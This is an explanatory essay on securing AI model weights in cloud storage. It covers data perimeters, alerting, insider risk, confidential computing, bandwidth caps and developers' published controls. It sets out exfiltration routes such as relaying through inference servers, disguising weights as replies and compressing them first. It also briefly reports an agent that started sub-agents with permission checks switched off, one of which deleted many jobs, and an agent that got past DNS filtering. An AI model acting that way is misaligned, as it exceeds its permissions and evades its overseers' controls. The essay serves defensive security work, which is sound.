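The policy would therefore block the Capital One theft in its most likely form, even if someone had repeated the bank's mistake with the firewall's permissions. The List Buckets command also wouldn't show the thief the weights bucket, because the bucket is in a different account.

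Relayed requests are still a risk, which a developer can reduce by separating the servers that receive customers' requests from those that load the weights. The public-facing servers then need neither a named role nor a named endpoint, so a leak like Capital One's would expose credentials that can't read the bucket. To get the weights, the thief would also have to break into the servers that load them.

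The thieves in the Anodot case also tried the vendor's stolen tokens on Salesforce, a customer-management platform, but were detected before they succeeded, according to RH-ISAC. An AI developer might give a similar vendor access to usage figures or server logs, but the vendor wouldn't need the weights, so S3 would reject its credentials for the weights bucket even if the thief worked from inside the vendor's systems. A Snowflake allowlist couldn't block a thief working from inside Anodot's systems, because Anodot had a legitimate reason to read its customers' tables.

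An inference partner needs the weights. If a thief gets into the partner's servers, the developer's network rules can't distinguish the thief's requests from the partner's.

### Equivalents on Google Cloud and Azure

Developers that use several clouds need equivalent rules on each, since a thief can choose the least protected copy. Google provides VPC Service Controls for this, and Microsoft provides the Azure network security perimeter.

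| | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials used from the internet | Refused unless a rule admits the request | Refused in enforced mode unless a rule admits the request |
| Developer's server copies weights to an outsider's storage on the same cloud | Refused | Needs a separate control |
| Replication | Google's transfer service needs extra setup | Built-in object replication doesn't work |
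| Partner's storage or servers | Need a rule if they belong to another organization | Need a rule or a private connection |
| Status for file storage | Generally available | Generally available since September 2025 |

Google Cloud customers draw a perimeter around projects, which are containers for buckets, servers and other resources. Resources inside can communicate freely, but Google blocks requests across the boundary unless the customer has written an ingress or egress rule to allow them. The weights should have their own perimeter, so that servers used for other work stay outside it. The perimeter also does part of what an AWS endpoint policy does by preventing servers inside from reaching buckets outside.

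The perimeter doesn't block traffic to other companies' services on the internet, and it doesn't fully control metadata such as bucket names. Google Cloud's *Set up a VPC Service Controls perimeter* says customers also need firewall, private connection and DNS settings to use it effectively. Presigned download links are less of a danger because Google still checks the network where someone uses the link, according to Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations*.

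That page also describes how a user can get data out through Google's monitoring service by putting it into custom metrics and having the resulting alerts sent to an outside email address. This might be enough to steal a password but is hardly practical for a model that takes up terabytes.

Google is still adding features to the product. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls release notes*, customers can limit an exception to certain sets of permissions. This feature entered preview in March 2025 and became generally available in April 2026. A tool that looks for sensitive services outside any perimeter entered preview in August. It could help a developer find a forgotten copy of its weights, but only in projects the tool examines.

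Azure's perimeter surrounds storage accounts and other managed services. Microsoft starts customers in transition mode, in which the storage account's old firewall settings can still admit a connection that no perimeter rule allows. A developer has to switch to enforced mode to get the protection listed in the table. Even then, the perimeter's rules don't apply to connections through private endpoints, Azure's counterpart to VPC endpoints, so the developer also needs to control who can create these endpoints for the weights account.

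TJ (2025), in *Protect your Storage accounts using network security perimeter*, announced that the perimeter fully supports storage accounts and described a case much like the Snowflake thefts, in which an attacker has a valid login. TJ claims that the perimeter blocks attackers on unapproved networks and on unapproved machines within a compromised network. The first claim fits Microsoft's documentation, but the second is too broad because an attacker's machine might be able to use the private endpoint.

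The outbound rules control only what the storage service sends, so a server that has already read the weights through a private endpoint can send them elsewhere unless a firewall blocks the transfer.

Gaps in Azure's perimeter support could also lead a developer to choose a weaker setup. Microsoft advises customers who need object replication or Azure Backup not to put the storage account in a perimeter. A developer storing weights would do better to keep the perimeter and copy the files with its own servers. Perimeter support is less mature for some other services, such as Azure OpenAI, where Microsoft lists it as a preview and doesn't recommend it for production work.

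### Why alerts are more informative here

Inference servers may read the weights every time they start, so an alert on every read would be useless. The combination of role and endpoint should change much less often. A developer can set alerts for new combinations and for denied S3 requests.

Suppose new deployments trigger 24 such alerts a year and configuration mistakes trigger another 12. If a thief triggers one more:

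share of alerts that are genuine = 1 / (1 + 36) = 1 in 37

The broad Snowflake rule in the earlier example produced 5,000 false alarms a year. At the same 15 minutes each, the developer's 36 false alarms take nine hours a year to review. If 30 of them match changes that somebody approved in advance, a program can filter those out, leaving people to review six false alarms and the alert triggered by the thief.

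These numbers are invented, but a developer would need about 14 new deployments or mistakes a day to reach 5,000 alerts. A research bucket will be noisier than one used only for inference, so the two should have separate alert rules.

A refused request is the best kind of warning because no file has left the bucket. If S3 serves the request, the developer has some time to respond because the model is so large. At a gigabit a second, two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to copy, compared with four minutes for the 30 gigabytes often cited for Capital One. A request relayed through an inference server wouldn't trigger either alert, since it uses a familiar role and endpoint. To catch it, the developer would have to look for an unusual number of reads or for reads when no server was starting.

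The alert rules have to suit each cloud's logs. On AWS, the developer must record file reads as well as account-level requests. Google Cloud warns that its storage logs don't always give the correct request type, so a rule that searches only for download requests could miss some downloads. Google Cloud also suggests setting up decoy perimeters to reveal people probing for access, and a bucket of fake weights would be an obvious choice for one.

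According to Microsoft, Azure automatically disables the alert rules in Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring product, if a customer applies a perimeter to a log workspace that uses it. An administrator trying to protect the logs could therefore accidentally switch off the alerts about the weights. Customers who keep ordinary logs in a separate perimeter can use a newer feature that links two perimeters so that logs can pass between them. *Network Security Perimeters*, a post on the personal blog Journey of the Geek, describes these links, which were in preview when the author tested them.

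### What developers have published

In May 2025, Anthropic said that it required two people to authorize access to model weights, allowed only approved software on certain devices, and had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These controls limit how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the weights. According to the accompanying report, the measures are meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers.

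All of this is self-reported, and the report's summary doesn't list a rule restricting which networks may read a storage bucket. Such a rule would block a thief using stolen credentials from elsewhere, while a bandwidth limit slows down one who is already inside the secure environment. A company that has built a bandwidth limit probably has some version of the network rule too, but the published list doesn't establish that.

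In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, Zvi says that the company's existing security measures should continue to apply to all its models and must now cover insider threats. He adds that Anthropic recommends RAND's fourth security level to the industry. That level aims to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and it includes isolated weight storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. The recommendation doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else has reached that level.

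Anthropic's statements also don't show how OpenAI, Google or other developers configure their storage. If a developer hasn't said whether it uses network rules, outsiders should treat the answer as unknown rather than assume it has none. A developer could disclose more without showing a thief which role or endpoint to attack. It could say whether every bucket of weights refuses requests from outside named networks, whether an organization-wide policy enforces this, and when an outside auditor last tested it.

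## What a perimeter around the weights bucket leaves open

The example policy would block requests like the ones used to copy data from Capital One's buckets, but it protects the weights only if nobody changes the policy without approval, the developer controls every machine that may read the bucket, no copies exist elsewhere, and the cloud provider enforces the rules. The Capital One and Snowflake thieves did not have to attack any of these conditions because they faced no such perimeter, but a stronger attacker could target whichever is weakest.

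### How strong the thieves were

RAND's 2024 framework sorts attacks on AI developers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each category has a matching security level, so a developer at level 3 can probably stop an OC3 attack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and extends the framework to the research know-how behind AI models.

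| Category | People and time | Budget | Who can do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, or experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers, or capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
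| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The categories describe operations, so the same person can fall into different ones at different times. Thompson's scan of millions of addresses resembles the random attacks in OC1. After the scan found Capital One, she used her own scripts and an engineer's knowledge of S3, which fits OC2. The Snowflake thieves had their own tool and a supply of stolen passwords, and might have managed an OC3 operation against a single target. But they used much the same commands against some 165 organizations, and the framework classifies capable groups as OC2 when they attack this way.

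Both thefts also relied on easy methods. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigurations. Blocking these methods is well worth doing, but it is little evidence that a developer could stop a state intelligence service. An OC4 operation can have 1,000 times the budget of an OC2 operation, and an OC5 operation 100,000 times.

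A state service also has methods the others lack. RAND listed 38 ways to attack model weights and judged eight feasible only for OC4 or OC5. States can intercept communications, and they keep stocks of zero-days, software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. A strong defence against one method doesn't make up for gaps elsewhere.

RAND's experts disagreed about how much protection a developer would need against states. Some thought level 3 was enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still says its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the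 standard of stopping such attackers.

### An administrator who changes the policy

Under the example policy, an administrator on a server behind a named endpoint can edit the bucket policy and add a role they control. The organization-wide policy would still block requests from endpoints in unlisted accounts, but whoever runs the organization's management account can detach that policy. An outsider who takes over an administrator's session gets the same powers.

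The usual defence is to require a second person's approval. A developer could use an SCP to stop everyone except an automated deployment role from changing the bucket policy, and have that role apply only changes that two people have approved. RAND recommends multi-party authorization from level 3, the first level meant to resist insiders.

Anthropic's two-person rule for access to the weights works in a similar way. An employee must authenticate with a physical security key and give a reason, and the second person's approval lasts only for a limited time, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code behind its security infrastructure. A developer that keeps its bucket policies in code can require the same kind of review for them.

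Two-person approval has several limits:

- Two people can collude, or one can deceive the other.
- A developer usually needs an emergency account in case the approval system fails, and that account bypasses the system.
- The management account needs the same rule, or its administrator can remove the SCP.
- An approver may stop reading the requests.

The last problem has been documented with Anthropic's coding agent, which asks employees to approve commands. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that their review appears weak against even simply disguised malicious commands, because almost none of the commands they see are malicious. Changes to a weights policy should be much rarer, which helps, but someone who has approved 50 harmless new endpoints may well approve the 51st without checking who owns it.

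Automatic tests can catch some of what a tired approver misses. Anthropic, for instance, runs tests to confirm that two machines that shouldn't be able to communicate can't. A developer could try to read a dummy file from an unlisted network after every policy change. This test would detect if somebody had opened the policy to the internet, but not if they had allowed a single extra endpoint.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls are enough against sophisticated insiders, the people best placed to abuse them. By its definition, this group includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The second person has to judge requests from these same insiders.

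### An intruder on a machine that may read the weights

S3 serves requests that come from an allowed role through an allowed endpoint, no matter who wrote them. An intruder might reach a machine with that access through a flaw in the inference software. RAND's list of attacks includes a prompt written to make the server run the attacker's code.

The intruder could also be one of the developer's own AI agents. ai.rud.is recounts an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The agents were not monitored, and staff found out only because of the deletion. The account does not suggest that the agents touched any weights, but if one had copied files instead of deleting jobs, nothing would have gone missing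 to alert staff.

From level 3 up, RAND recommends a narrow interface, meaning software that lets staff perform particular tasks with the model, such as running a prompt, without giving them the files. The software should be short and use as little outside code as possible. This reduces the number of people and programs that can copy the weights. But some program still has to load the weights, and an intruder who takes over that program can read everything it reads.

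The developer's remaining option is to control what leaves the machine. Filtering by destination helps, but outbound filters can fail. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had got past DNS filtering. An intruder on an inference server might not need a forbidden destination, because they could open an ordinary customer account and receive the weights disguised as replies.

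### Copies outside the bucket

When an inference server loads a model, it creates a copy in memory and perhaps another on disk, and the bucket policy covers neither. Training machines hold weights newer than the last saved checkpoint. There may also be backups, disk snapshots, researchers' modified models and copies held by partners.

RAND treats stealing a less secure copy of the weights as a separate method of attack, since a thief who finds one can ignore the defences around the original. From security level 2, it recommends that developers keep the weights on a small number of monitored systems, which it calls a prerequisite for many other controls.

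A developer can also restrict where new copies go. Anthropic says it uses cloud policies to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. A developer can also encrypt disks and backups with a key that only the inference and training roles may use, so a stolen snapshot is useless without the key. This encryption doesn't help against an intruder on a running server, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them.

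Copies of the weights held by partners are harder to control. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its Opus 4.6 model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. Anthropic requires partners to have security equivalent to its own, including access approval, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. But it has to rely on partners to comply and on audits to reveal whether they do.

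The number of places to protect is also growing. Anthropic expects its exposure to increase as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven, according to ai.rud.is. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for securing its data centres physically and for securing its computing platforms, because it is building more of its own data centres and running more software directly on physical servers. A developer that runs its own storage has to build its own version of the bucket policy and prevent theft of the disks.

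### A compromised cloud provider

S3 both stores the files and checks the policy, so an attacker who controlled the provider's internal systems might read the files without triggering any check. Neither the Capital One theft nor the Snowflake theft worked this way. Anthropic considered supply-chain threats, including attacks on cloud providers, when it designed its protections.

A developer can encrypt the weights before uploading them, using a key the provider doesn't hold. This protects the stored copy, but the inference server has to decrypt the weights, and that server often belongs to the same provider.

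Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping data encrypted in memory while a program uses it. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The processor sets aside protected memory, which it encrypts with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. It signs a statement identifying the program that it has loaded there.
3. The developer's key service checks the statement and releases the key to the weights only if it recognizes the program.
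4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

The provider's administrators, and the software that divides its machines among customers, can then access only encrypted data. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, and RAND includes it at level 4. In mid-2024, more than two years ago, RAND considered the technology too immature for production use.

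Even mature confidential computing would leave some risk. The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the cloud provider. An approved program with a flaw can still leak the weights, because it has to work with them decrypted. And an attacker inside the provider's building may be able to tamper with the hardware or infer secrets from its timing or power use. A state intelligence service is the attacker most likely to have the access and skill to do this.

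### Limits on outbound volume

Storage policies don't limit how much data a role can take, but an outbound volume limit at the edge of the network does. This limit doesn't protect copies held by partners, but it can help against a corrupt administrator, an intruder on an inference server or a thief who finds a forgotten copy, as long as the data has to cross the network it covers.

Weights suit this control because they are so large:

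time to copy = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ transfer speed

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2.1 terabytes, which is 70 times the 30 gigabytes often cited for the Capital One theft. Under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a thief could have taken all the Capital One data within a day but would need three weeks to take the model.

However, a thief may not need to send out two bytes per parameter. Developers often round a model's parameters to save memory, which usually makes the model somewhat worse, and a thief could do the same before sending the files out.

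| Storage per parameter | Size of the model | At 1 gigabit a second | Under a cap of 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2.1 TB | 4.7 hours | 21 days |
| 1 byte | 1.05 TB | 2.3 hours | 10.5 days |
| Half a byte | 525 GB | 1.2 hours | A little over 5 days |

The cap has to apply to the whole environment. If each machine has its own allowance of 100 gigabytes, an intruder who controls 21 machines can take the full model in a day.

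A cap also only delays a theft, giving somebody time to notice it. Capital One learned of its theft after 117 days. In that time, a thief who stayed just under the cap could have taken five complete copies of the model. The developer therefore needs an alert that triggers well below the cap and someone with the authority to cut the connection.

The main objection is that a developer can't cut off the servers that hold the weights, because inference has to send replies to customers. A busy service may legitimately send more than 100 gigabytes a day. RAND reports a heated debate over rate limits. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful and said they hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

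For text, the objection is weaker than it looks, because replies are tiny compared with the model. Suppose, for illustration, that an inference server produces 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each. It sends out about 1.7 gigabytes a day. If outgoing traffic were limited to that rate, a thief using that one server would need more than three years to copy the model. An intruder who controlled 1,000 such servers would need only a little over a day, so the developer would also have to prevent a break-in on one server from spreading to others. Images, audio and video require much higher limits.

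Large legitimate transfers are harder to handle. Whenever a developer releases a model, it has to send terabytes of weights to other regions and perhaps to partners. Each transfer needs an exemption from the cap, which a thief would try to use. Scheduling these transfers and requiring two people to approve them would reduce the risk.

An intruder who controls a server can switch off a limit enforced by that server's software, so RAND's level 4 calls for limits enforced by hardware.

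No practical volume limit would stop distillation, in which a rival imitates a model by training another one on its replies. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts, which would total one gigabyte at 100 kilobytes each. Volume limits also would not protect the research know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss, some of which an employee could give away in a short conversation.

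### Anthropic's bandwidth controls since 2025

In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic said its bandwidth controls use the large size of the weights to the defender's advantage. If its systems detect unusual bandwidth use that could be theft, they can block the traffic. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of its network. It also said that building the controls had forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It hasn't published the limits, so outsiders can't work out how many days they would add to a theft.

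In February 2026, Anthropic listed the bandwidth controls among ten notable protections for its weights. In the same list, it said it rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials, so that stolen tokens are useless on an attacker's own machines. This is the network condition of a data perimeter, and Anthropic had not made clear in its 2025 announcement whether it used one.

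The August 2026 risk report lists the same ten controls, but with caveats on six of them redacted, according to ai.rud.is. The public version doesn't identify the six, so readers can't tell whether the bandwidth limits or the network rule have significant gaps.

Anthropic has also considered moving the weights to an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, without matching physical security, to measure how much isolation would slow down its staff. It said it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

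The same update describes a prototype that checks whether replies came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic presents it as a way to detect tampering, but it might also expose an intruder hiding pieces of the model in replies. An inference system that serves customers can't be completely isolated, because prompts have to come in and replies go out. Even RAND's level 5, which calls for storing weights on a fully isolated network, makes an exception for production use.
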